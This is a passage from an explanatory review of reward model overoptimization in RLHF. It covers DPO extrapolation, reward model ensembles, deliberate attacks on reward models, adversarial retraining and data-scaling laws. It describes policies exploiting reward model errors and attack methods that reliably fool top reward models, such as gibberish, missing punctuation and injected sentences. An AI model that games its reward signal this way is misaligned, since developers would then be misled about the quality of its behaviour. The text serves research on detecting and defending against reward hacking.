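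They also trained small recurrent networks on three demonstrations and one comparison from an artificial task in which every possible sequence could be listed. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, and the probability of the preferred sequence could fall considerably. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as expected if many solutions fit the data equally well.

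Some of the extrapolation followed simple features such as summary length, which accounted for more of the implicit reward on held-out prompts in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. But length did not explain the whole decline, because DPO with a length correction still declined, possibly more than without it.

Whether this is the same failure as in RLHF is less certain. Rafailov and colleagues say the causes may be distinct. Within each model size, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons had no visible relation to the policy's quality.

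The implicit reward is also less accurate than a separately trained reward model on unfamiliar data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained separate reward models and DPO policies on the same comparisons, starting from three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often each scored the preferred response higher. On held-out data from the training source, the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, effectively a tie. On data from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90%. Across five settings with shifted data, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. It also did worse when only the prompts or only the source of the responses changed.

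The decline under DPO may therefore come earlier or be steeper than it would for a policy trained against a separate reward model on the same data. Rafailov and colleagues' results make it plausible that bad extrapolation can produce a rise and a fall without any trial and error. They cannot show that this happened in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the optimizer had access to scores.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

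Another approach is to keep the optimizer's access to scores and ask how much the errors depend on the particular reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the dynamic between a policy and its reward model "semi-adversarial". The policy can increase its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, and the shift in its responses also makes errors more likely.

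They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

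The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. On the Reddit summarization task, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points across all tasks and model sizes.

The reward models agreed less once one of them had selected the responses. In the best-of-n experiments, one reward model selected a summary from n candidates and the others scored it. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter models. Each gain is the average score of the selected summaries minus the average score of an unselected summary, calculated from Eisenstein and colleagues' published averages.

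| Draws (n) | Gain by the selecting model's score | Gain by models with the same pretraining | Gain by models with different pretraining | Last gain as a share of the first | Models with different pretraining make the same pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 76% | 78% |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 76% | 50% |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 76% | 26% |

The selecting model scored its own selections highest, models that shared its pretraining scored them lower, and models with different pretraining scored them lowest. All the models were trained on the same preference data, so the way a reward model extrapolates must depend partly on what it learned in pretraining.

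The widening gap seems to favour the robustness explanation, because part of each apparent gain exists only in the selecting model's scores. But that part stays at about 24% of the gain however large n becomes. To see what this implies, write the score from reward model A as

r_A = g + s + u_A

where g is true quality, s is an error common to all the reward models, and u_A is an error peculiar to A. If these are independent and normally distributed, with the same variances in every model, then selecting by A's score raises another model's score by a fixed fraction of the rise in A's:

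fraction = (Var(g) + Var(s)) / (Var(g) + Var(s) + Var(u))

A fraction of 76% implies that about a quarter of the variation in scores among summaries of the same post is specific to the individual model.

Rare, very large errors would hardly matter at n = 2 but would make up more of the apparent gain as n increased, so the fraction would fall. Across the two tasks with published figures and the three model sizes, the fraction fell by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points from n = 2 to the largest n. Within this range of n, then, the errors peculiar to one model behave much like mild noise, which cannot make the gold reward fall.

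Sixty-four draws cover a short range, though, only 3.2 nats, and a flaw in one response in 10,000 would seldom have come up. There was also no decline by that point. A larger reward model, used as the judge, still scored the picked summary above an ordinary one on 85% of posts.

A decline did appear under reinforcement learning. Policies that were trained with the smallest reward models to summarize posts had an average judge score of −0.97 under a strong KL penalty. The average rose to −0.40 as the penalty weakened, then fell to −1.78 under the weakest one. The reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries also became less similar as training went on, especially when the penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining.

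With the largest reward models, the judge's score for summaries kept rising, from −0.74 to 1.73. But this judge had learned from the same preference data as the reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those preferences, they found more overoptimization, with win rates that fell at high KL divergence. The first judge was larger than the reward models and had its own pretraining, so it should have exposed errors peculiar to individual reward models. It probably missed some errors because it had learned the same mistakes from the same data, although PaLM 2 could also have biases of its own.

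Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such shared mistakes by comparing policies before and after training.

- In a dialogue task, about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After optimization about half were.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original.
- Where the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

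These changes appeared even when the policy optimized the average score of five reward models with different pretraining, so most or all of the five must have shared the errors. The generalization explanation fits well here. The preference data for Reddit posts slightly favoured summaries that were longer and copied more from the original, and the reward models extended both preferences far beyond the examples they had seen.

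This part of the evidence is selective, because the researchers looked for dramatic changes, and a mistake that every reward model makes is more likely to be conspicuous. The best-of-n comparison is limited in a different way, because it measures how much of a score the models share but cannot separate true quality, g, from shared error, s.

### An attack on purpose

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, examined what happens when a policy's training rewards it for finding a reward model's severe errors. Their method needs the reward model under attack, r₁, and a second reward model, r₂, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacking policy's reward is

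r₁(x, y) − λ·r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) > T(x)

r₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

Here T(x) is the average score that r₁ gives to the reference policy's responses to the prompt. The constant C ensures that a response below this threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it.

The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on both reward models gets a reward of 1 − 10 = −9, while one that scores 1 on the target model and −2 on the second gets 1 + 20 = 21. Once a response has passed the threshold, nearly all the remaining reward comes from lowering its score on the second model. The policy therefore learns to write responses that score above average on the target model and very low on the second. The method assumes that the second model is right when the two disagree, so the researchers checked the results against independent judgements.

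Bukharin and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained the two smaller reward models on its labels, using the same data in different random orders. They then compared the attack with ordinary optimization against the target. They ran the ordinary optimization for 150 steps, although the policy was at its best after 50. They also tried two older attacks on text classifiers.

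Under the standard criterion, an attack succeeded if the target ranked the response above an alternative and the gold model ranked it below. Under the strict criterion, the target had to score the response above average and the gold model had to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.

| Source of the responses | Standard success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking policy | 99% | 93% |
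| Ordinary optimization, three times past its best point | 8% | 3% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 10% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |

These figures are for training prompts. On held-out prompts, the attacking policy succeeded every time by both criteria, and ordinary optimization succeeded 8% and 1% of the time.

The researchers then attacked three public reward models that ranked among the best on RewardBench. Four people judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced each response.

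| Reward model | Attacking policy | Ordinary optimization | Weakness that the attack exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Responses that only repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long response |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Responses without punctuation |

Reward models with excellent benchmark scores make errors that no person would make, and an 8-billion-parameter policy can learn to trigger them reliably. Retraining the reward models on these attacks made the next round harder. The robustness explanation previously lacked such direct evidence about reward models.

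But the same experiment suggests that ordinary optimization seldom finds these errors. The overoptimized policy's responses were often good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Its low success rate means the target and gold models seldom disagreed about its responses in the way an attack requires, even at three times the best number of steps.

Even a deliberate search for errors needed a carefully chosen objective. When Bukharin and colleagues tested versions of the attack with parts removed, strict success fell to 16% in the version that weighted the two reward models equally and to zero in the version without the threshold. If severe errors were easy to find by chance, a policy rewarded simply for making two reward models disagree should have found more of them.

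The contrast between the attack and ordinary training, 99% against 8%, is weaker evidence than it appears, for three reasons. Bukharin and colleagues do not report KL divergence for either policy, so the attacking policy may have moved much further from the reference policy. The attacking policy also had information that a policy in RLHF lacks, because the second model's score indicated where the target was likely to be wrong. Finally, the ordinary policy had apparently not deteriorated much after 150 steps, so a longer run might have found worse errors.

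The attacks mostly failed to transfer, with some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Scattered, model-specific errors would produce this result, but the method itself selects for such errors. When the target was the 340-billion-parameter model, the 70-billion-parameter one served as r₂, so the attacking policy was rewarded most when that model gave its responses low scores. Those attacks were therefore very unlikely to work on both. The attack on the 70-billion-parameter model used a different second model, so its failure against the larger one is stronger evidence of model-specific errors.

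For the same reason, the attack misses any error that both reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Eisenstein and colleagues found mostly shared errors in policies trained in the ordinary way. The two studies may therefore have found different kinds of error in similar reward models, shared errors through ordinary optimization and unshared ones through the attack.

### The size of the policy

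Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a proxy with 12 million parameters. The gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both policies. They repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and saw similar results. This is expected under the generalization explanation, in which the decline depends on how far the policy moves from its starting point.

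They suggest a possible reason, based on earlier work that treats RLHF as Bayesian inference. The reference policy acts as the prior and the reward as the evidence in the formula for the best policy. A larger policy starts from a better prior because it imitates human demonstrations more accurately, but the evidence is the same. The formula has no term for how skilled a policy is at finding the reward model's errors.

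Gao and colleagues cite a contrary result from a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt. In some reinforcement learning environments, the study found phase transitions in which more capable agents abruptly began to do worse on the true reward.

Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models were less prone to overoptimization under direct alignment. But in DPO a single network determines both the policy and the implicit reward, so a larger network presumably improves the reward as well, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy's strength.

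Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic experiment changed what the policy was rewarded for while keeping its size fixed. The attacking policy and the ordinary one both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, but their success rates were 99% and 8%. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a fivefold increase in policy size made almost no difference to the peak. A search for one model's errors can succeed, but greater size alone doesn't seem to have led Gao and colleagues' larger policy to carry out that search.

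### Equal divergence with and without access

None of these experiments compares policies that had access to the target reward model's scores with policies that didn't, at equal distance from the reference policy. That comparison would address the disagreement directly. It needs a gold standard, a target reward model and a *twin*, a reward model trained on the same comparisons but from a different pretraining seed. Researchers would produce responses in three ways, all at the same KL divergence, and measure how much the target overrates them.

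| How the responses arise | Access to the target's scores | Prediction if the failure is one of robustness | Prediction if it is one of generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization against the target | Yes | Large overrating | Large overrating |
| Optimization against the twin | No | Little overrating | Large overrating |
| Imitation of another language model's responses | No | Small errors | Large errors, in one or both directions |

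Best-of-n lets us compare the target and the twin with fairly little compute. The formula for its KL divergence depends only on n, so selecting with either reward model at the same n gives the same KL divergence by that formula. Both models can rank the same candidates, and the gold model can score the responses selected by each.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at n = 60,000 the target's picks and the twin's picks both have a gold reward of 0.66, but the target gives its own picks an average score of 4.0, overrating them by 3.34 points. The target will then give the twin's picks a score of about 4.0 if the two reward models share all their errors, and about 0.66 if they share none. A score of 3.0 would mean that 70% of the overrating carries over.

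Eisenstein and colleagues have already done part of this. They measured how reward models score each other's picks, but they had no gold reward on the same scale and went only up to n = 64, before any decline. Gao and colleagues had a gold reward and went to n = 60,000, but they scored each proxy's picks only with that proxy and the gold model. To combine the designs, one would train several proxies from different pretraining seeds and have each score the others' picks.

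A defender of the robustness explanation could object that attacks sometimes transfer between models, so high scores for the twin's picks would not prove that the errors are ordinary. The imitated responses avoid this problem because no reward model was used to choose them. Hong and colleagues came close to this condition in their tests on new sources of responses, but they did not match KL divergence to that of an optimized policy.

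But matching the divergence doesn't guarantee that the responses are equally unfamiliar. If imitation mostly changed spelling or punctuation, the target might score the responses accurately only because those changes are superficial. Researchers would have to repeat the test with several language models and amounts of divergence.

The target might overrate the twin's picks and still score the imitated responses accurately. In that case, the decline would require a search for high scores, but not one aimed at a particular reward model's errors, because any reward model trained on the same comparisons would lead the policy to much the same errors.

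## What adversarial training of reward models achieves

Anyone who accepts the robustness explanation will want to train reward models adversarially, because labelling random responses rarely uncovers scattered errors. The aim is to choose the reward model's parameters θ so that its worst-case error is small:

minimize over θ: E_x[ max over y in S(x) of e_θ(x, y) ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum over all possible text, so developers search for bad failures instead, and the quality of that search limits the protection. Retraining also changes the scores of responses the search never visited, which may create new errors, so developers have to restart the search after each round.

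Bukharin and colleagues trace the idea of adversarially training reward models to a 2016 proposal by Amodei and others, in which people would label the cases where they disagreed with the reward model. The 2016 paper did not implement the proposal, and paying people to check the many responses required would have been expensive.

### Retraining on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues' version of adversarial training needs no new human labels. They train an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low, then turn those responses into training data.

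1. They keep a response only if the target scores it above the reference policy's average and the attack's measure of disagreement, r₁ − λ·r₂, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the reference policy's responses. In the synthetic experiment, this filter raised the attack's strict success rate from 73% to 93%.
2. They pair each attack, as the rejected response, with an ordinary response from the reference policy as the chosen one. The chosen response must itself have an above-average score, which helps to exclude poor ones.
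3. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. They attack the new reward model, add the new failures to the data and retrain. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and they stopped.

In the synthetic experiment, policies optimized against the retrained reward model showed little of the usual decline in gold reward, and their answers grew little in length. Their peak gold reward was only slightly higher, however. In a second experiment, on a public preference dataset, Bukharin and colleagues had two large language models and a reward model judge the policies on 128 held-out prompts. With adversarial training, policies kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The retrained reward model's accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, rising from 83.3% to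 84.0%.

A much later decline with only a slightly higher peak is odd. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, the height of the peak is b times its distance, and a larger proxy lowers only b. If a = 3b, enlarging the proxy enough to triple the peak's distance would also make the peak 2.2 times as high. Adversarial training therefore seems to have had a different effect from enlarging the reward model. Perhaps it removed severe errors that a policy reaches late in training but left the ordinary ones that limit how good the policy can get. The result could also arise because training steps only roughly track distance, or because the policy started as a competent chat model and had little left to gain.

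In either case, a developer who can measure true quality could stop an ordinary run when that quality peaks and lose very little, so adversarial training is more useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak occurs.

Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits the attacks because they are too similar. Rounds after the second brought minimal gain.

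The procedure takes three times as much computation as standard training. On Nvidia's A100 processors, training an ordinary reward model took 32 processor-hours and optimizing a policy took 192, or 224 in total. Each adversarial round adds 192 hours for the attacking policy and 32 for the new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

### Adding data without a search

The method in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) did surprisingly well in the same comparison with much less compute. It starts from the observation that a response may be preferred because it answers the prompt better or because it has features that attract votes whatever the prompt is, such as length or bold text. If 80% of preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can predict 80% of the labels by counting words. Both responses in an ordinary pair are on topic, so the model can learn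 to do this without using the prompt much.

Liu and colleagues counter this by shuffling the dataset. They take a prompt's own two responses together with four responses that belong to two other, randomly chosen prompts. These six responses form 15 pairs:

- One is the original comparison, which keeps its label.
- Eight contain one response that belongs to the prompt and one that doesn't. The one that belongs is the winner, even if people rejected it in the original comparison.
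- Six contain only responses to other prompts, and the label is a tie.

In the eight mixed pairs, the longer response wins only half the time, because shuffling gives winners and losers the same distribution of lengths. So although a reward model that counts words would predict 80% of the original labels, it would predict only 53% of all the labels that have a winner. It would also be wrong about every tie between responses of different lengths.

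The method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained by DPO with the new reward model scored 8.31 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, compared with 7.27 for a policy trained with the old one. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures win rates corrected for length, the policy trained with the new reward model scored 52.5% and the other scored 33.5%. These gains are large and the data required no new labels, but the results don't show how much optimization the reward model could withstand, because the policies were tested only after training.

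Bukharin and colleagues tested that by adding mismatched examples to the reward models' training data, in amounts two, three or five times the size of the original dataset, and then optimizing policies against those models. They call *RRM* "quite a strong baseline", though training with adversarial examples was much more stable. They add that developers could combine the two methods.

They also tried the mismatched responses as attacks. On 128 prompts, the ordinary reward model never ranked a response to some other prompt above the prompt's own response when the gold model ranked them the other way. It already ranked such pairs correctly, so the benefit of training on them can't have come from correcting the rankings. Larger margins may have helped. The ties in Liu and colleagues' recipe may also have helped, since a reward model can rank every on-topic response first and still score the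 longer of two off-topic responses higher.

Training on mismatched examples also takes relatively little compute. If training time grows in proportion to the data, adding mismatched examples amounting to five times the original dataset would take about 160 more processor-hours, compared with the 448 added by the two adversarial rounds.

### Whether protection carries over between attacks

A reward model that withstands one attack may still fail under another. Tamber and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model against several kinds of attack separately, and then exposed each version to all of them. They used four attacks:

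- *Rudimentary edits* insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- *Gradient-guided swaps* use the reward model's own parameters to choose which words or parts of words to replace.
- *Fluent swaps* use a second language model to propose replacements that fit the context.
- *Sentence injection* inserts an unrelated sentence into a good response, and succeeds if the score rises at all.

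To train against an attack, Tamber and colleagues make one edit to a response y, producing y′, and add a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

The penalty is zero unless the edit raises the score, and the weight w sets the strength of the training. They used this penalty for all the attacks except fluent swaps. They also tried projected gradient descent (PGD), which shifts the numbers that represent each word in the direction that increases the loss most. Another method penalized the model for scoring paraphrases differently. The combined method uses everything except the paraphrase penalty. The table gives results at medium strength.

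| Training | Rudimentary edits succeed | Gradient-guided swaps succeed | Fluent swaps succeed | Sentence injection succeeds | Loss on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 0.184 |
| Rudimentary edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 0.174 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 0.176 |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 0.174 |
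| Sentence injection | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 0.173 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 0.171 |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 0.177 |

Training against rudimentary edits gives some protection against gradient-guided swaps, and vice versa, but neither protects much against injected sentences. No method protected much against fluent swaps, which produce the most readable text of the three editing attacks and so are probably closest to what a policy would write. The combined method did make fluent swaps harder, raising the average number of edits from 49 to 83.

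Training on injected sentences protected the reward model against simple edits better than PGD did. PGD computes a change that harms the specific model, while the injected sentences came from Wikipedia and a web-search dataset, apparently without a search for the most harmful ones. As with *RRM*, the data helped even though it wasn't chosen to target the model's errors. The comparison is imperfect because PGD changes internal representations, while the test attacks change text.

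Every method also lowered the loss on held-out data, so adversarial training improved average performance along with worst-case performance. But training on paraphrases, which reduced the loss most, gave almost no protection. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 models trained on 26 million preference pairs. Sentence injection succeeded more often as model size increased from 1 to 8 billion parameters, while the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to attack by editing.

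To see whether any of this helps in RLHF, they optimized an 8-billion-parameter policy separately against an ordinary reward model and two given the combined training, at medium and high strength. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts.

| Reward models used to train the first and second policy | KL penalty β | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
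|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium strength, ordinary | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium strength, ordinary | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High strength, ordinary | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High strength, ordinary | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |
| Medium strength, high strength | 0.01 | 45.6% | 11.0% | 43.4% |
| Medium strength, high strength | 0.02 | 42.1% | 14.7% | 43.2% |

The policies trained with adversarially trained reward models won 52% to 54% of the comparisons that weren't ties, a small but statistically significant advantage in all four cases. The differences between medium and high strength were not significant.

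The high-strength reward model had a higher held-out loss than the ordinary one but produced better policies. Tamber and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness has benefits beyond accuracy on a fixed test. It is the best evidence in their study for the robustness view. However, the medium-strength model was more accurate than the high-strength one, and its policies were no better. Between these two models, neither greater accuracy nor stronger adversarial training made a measurable difference to the policies.

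It's also doubtful that these runs reached the decline. The policies trained with adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the reference policy, which would help if the ordinary policy had gone past its peak. But with the ordinary reward model, the policy under the weaker penalty did better against the initial model (55.5% to 39.2%) than the one under the stronger penalty (52.5% to 40.3%), so more optimization was apparently still helping. If so, the experiment shows that adversarial training can produce a somewhat better reward signal, but provides little evidence about overoptimization.

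### Searches guided by the reward model itself

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that searches for a reward model's failures without a second reward model or a trained attacker. A well-behaved language model writes a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step, the search picks one of the model's five most probable tokens, keeping the reward model's score low without making the text too improbable. The finished response should be good, because a well-behaved model might have written each token, but the reward model scores it too low. To find the opposite kind of failure, a bad response with a high score, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences.

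Pathmanathan and Huang apply the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which their earlier work found to have an outsized influence on training. They keep the variants that reverse the correct ranking, add them to the training data and train a new reward model from scratch. Training the existing reward model further on these variants alone reduced its accuracy on ordinary comparisons from 68.8% to 51.5%, close to guessing, while the model trained from scratch reached 67.0%.

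They tested the new reward models on responses that another language model had altered with padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. A later version of the work, Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, reports an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45% across models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, although resistance to capital letters got slightly worse. Policies trained or selected with the new reward models were about as good as before or slightly better. But best-of-16 sampling diverges from the original policy by only 1.8 nats, and the PPO runs stopped early, so neither was a severe test of overoptimization.

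Some of the failures that the search found don't look like isolated weak spots. Several published examples of undervalued responses refuse harmful or dubious requests but contain stray capitals or misspellings. One refused to help with a crime and scored −1.2, while two answers that explained how to commit it scored 3.3 and 2.1. A reward model that undervalued refusals in general would produce the same examples.

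Two studies from 2026 try to correct the scores without retraining the reward model. *HARVE* uses a small set of good responses, each matched with one that exploits a known weakness, to find directions in the hidden state associated with the exploits. It then removes those directions from the weights W that turn the hidden state into a score. On a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit, this worked better than fine-tuning for eight reward models. Beigi and colleagues use their Auditor to reduce the reward for responses it flags as likely exploits. An Auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others.

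Both results are further signs that many exploits have something in common. However, *HARVE*'s benchmark covers only known kinds of exploit, and a policy under strong optimization may find others.

### From the remedy to the diagnosis

Training on worst-case errors could delay overoptimization even if those errors did not cause it, because the added examples are also new data from outside the training distribution. Bukharin and colleagues select their attacks for being out of distribution, and Pathmanathan and Huang describe REFORM as data augmentation with out-of-distribution samples. Preference datasets consist largely of competent answers, so adding a thousand pairs in which the rejected response is gibberish or lacks punctuation would also help a reward model whose only problem was that it had seen too little bad text.

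To separate the two effects, researchers would add equal numbers of pairs from different sources to the same preference data, train a reward model on each mixture, and compare the gold reward of the resulting policies at equal KL divergence.

| Source of the added responses | Unlike the training data? | Chosen because this reward model errs on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on this reward model | Yes | Yes |
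| Attacks on another reward model trained with a different seed | Yes | No |
| Responses to other prompts | Yes, for the prompt | No |
| Ordinary responses from a partly optimized policy | Somewhat | Partly |

If the robustness explanation is right, training on attacks on this reward model should delay the decline far more than training on the same number of pairs from any other source. If the generalization explanation is right, other unfamiliar responses should work about as well, provided they cover the region the policy moves into. Attacks on another reward model would be the cleanest control because they should be just as strange, but this reward model would probably score most of them correctly already, given how poorly Bukharin and colleagues' attacks transferred.

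A fair test would give each source of pairs the same total budget for searching and labelling, not the same number of pairs. The adversarial pairs needed no human labels but took 448 extra processor-hours. If a processor costs $2 an hour and a human comparison costs $1, that extra computation costs as much as about 900 labelled comparisons between the policy's own responses.

The *RRM* comparison is the closest thing to this experiment so far, and it partly supports both sides. Mismatched examples made training considerably more stable even though the reward model already ranked them correctly, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the model's errors. But roughly 1,000 adversarial pairs per round helped more than several datasets' worth of mismatched ones, so examples aimed at the model's errors were far more useful per pair.

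Training on about 2,000 pairs over two rounds was enough to defeat the attack, even on new prompts. This counts against the strictest form of the robustness explanation, in which the errors are isolated, because correcting a thousand isolated errors would have left the attacking policy with plenty of others. A different or longer attack might still succeed, but the errors that this one exploited must have belonged to a few broad kinds, each of which the reward model learned to recognize from examples.

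## What more and fresher preference data achieves

If a reward model can learn to recognize a kind of error from examples, ordinary preference data should be able to supply those examples. Under the generalization explanation, developers should therefore collect more comparisons of the reference policy's responses, so that the dataset contains more of the uncommon ones, or collect new comparisons from the policy as it changes.

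### Below and above 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons as well as the size of their proxies. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance, and optimizing against them did little to raise the gold reward. Above that number, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. More data also made the gold reward rise higher and fall less afterwards. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to pass the threshold. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the threshold may be specific to the set-up.

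Small datasets also give a network fewer training steps, which might have been the real problem. To check, the researchers trained some proxies four times on the same 2,000 comparisons. A proxy that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693.

| Comparisons | Passes through the data | Loss on held-out data | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 | 0.009 |
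| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Four passes through 2,000 comparisons take as many steps as one pass through 8,000, but they improved on chance by only a quarter as much and did not change gold reward. Repeating the same comparisons could not supply the information the proxies lacked. The generalization explanation predicts this, but a proxy this close to chance is wrong almost everywhere, so the result reveals little about the errors of a good one.

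Gao and colleagues found no formula for the effect of data as tidy as the ones they had for model size.

### A law for the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a law in which the maximum gain from optimization grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

They derive it from a simplified model. There is a fixed pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant. Labellers compare M pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. No policy can then gain more than

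s·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit from K is the bound of s·√(2K) mentioned earlier. It follows from a standard inequality, which holds for any positive number t:

gain ≤ K/t + t·s²/2

This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/s, where the two terms are equal and add up to s·√(2K). Roughly, responses z standard deviations above the average have a probability of e^(−z²/2), so a policy that routinely produces them has a divergence of about z²/2 nats. A policy limited to K nats can therefore reach about z = √(2K).

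The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing any other response gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most s·√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the second limit. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing a response that nobody compared.

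Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can come close to these limits by comparing each of about √(2M) responses with every other. This uses all M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For large M and K, the gain is at least about s·√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because log √M is half of log M, this guaranteed gain and the upper limit differ by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels don't change the form of the law, but it may take more comparisons before it holds.

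The ceiling grows with the square root of log M, so raising it takes a lot more data. Leaving constants aside, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5 and the ceiling by 12%, since √(11.5/9.2) is 1.12. The next tenfold increase raises the ceiling by less than 10%. Each tenfold increase justifies adding log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL budget, which allows about ten times as many draws in best-of-n. This addition is the same whatever fraction p of the pool is relevant to each prompt, but the percentage rise in the ceiling depends on p. If p is only 1%, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 22%, because log(pM) goes from 4.6 to 6.9.

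### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with their 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of three sizes. They enlarged the training set by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, from two prompts (600 comparisons) to 1,000 (300,000 comparisons). For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They fitted a + b·√(log M) to these peaks, where a and b are free constants.

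With exact labels, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks (r²), depending on the size of the proxy. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, it still accounted for about 95% to 96%. The results were much the same when an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which reweights the 8,192 responses according to their proxy rewards, replaced best-of-n.

The experiment supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than it supports the specific form √(log M). For the smallest proxy with exact labels, r² was 0.992 with √(log M), 0.990 with log M, 0.803 with √M and 0.571 with M. The first two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √(log M) did fit significantly better than log M.

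The theory also differs from the experiment in assuming that comparisons carry no information about responses outside the dataset. In the experiment, the 128 test prompts were new and best-of-n chose among new responses to them, so every gain depended on the proxy's ability to generalize. The theory represents that ability only through p, the overlap between prompts. Best-of-n used at most 8.0 nats, so the amount of data could still have been the tighter limit at 300,000 comparisons only if p was about half a percent or less. That is possible, but nobody has measured p independently.

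### A ceiling on the gold reward

The law describes how high the gold reward can go but doesn't explain why the reward falls. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), increasing K further doesn't change the limit.

Expected gold reward would not fall under optimization against the proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof. That proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. For any policy that has no information beyond those comparisons, the average proxy reward equals the expected gold reward, so raising one raises the other by the same amount. This holds even with very little data, because a response that nobody compared gets the average score and optimization does not favor it.

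A trained network has no such safeguard. It extrapolates to responses that nobody compared and may score one of them above every response in the dataset. The fall in gold reward must come from such departures from the ideal use of the data. These departures could be scattered or systematic, so the law is compatible with both the robustness and the generalization explanations. The law does help in choosing a KL budget, since any divergence beyond log(1 + 2pM) adds risk without raising the ceiling.

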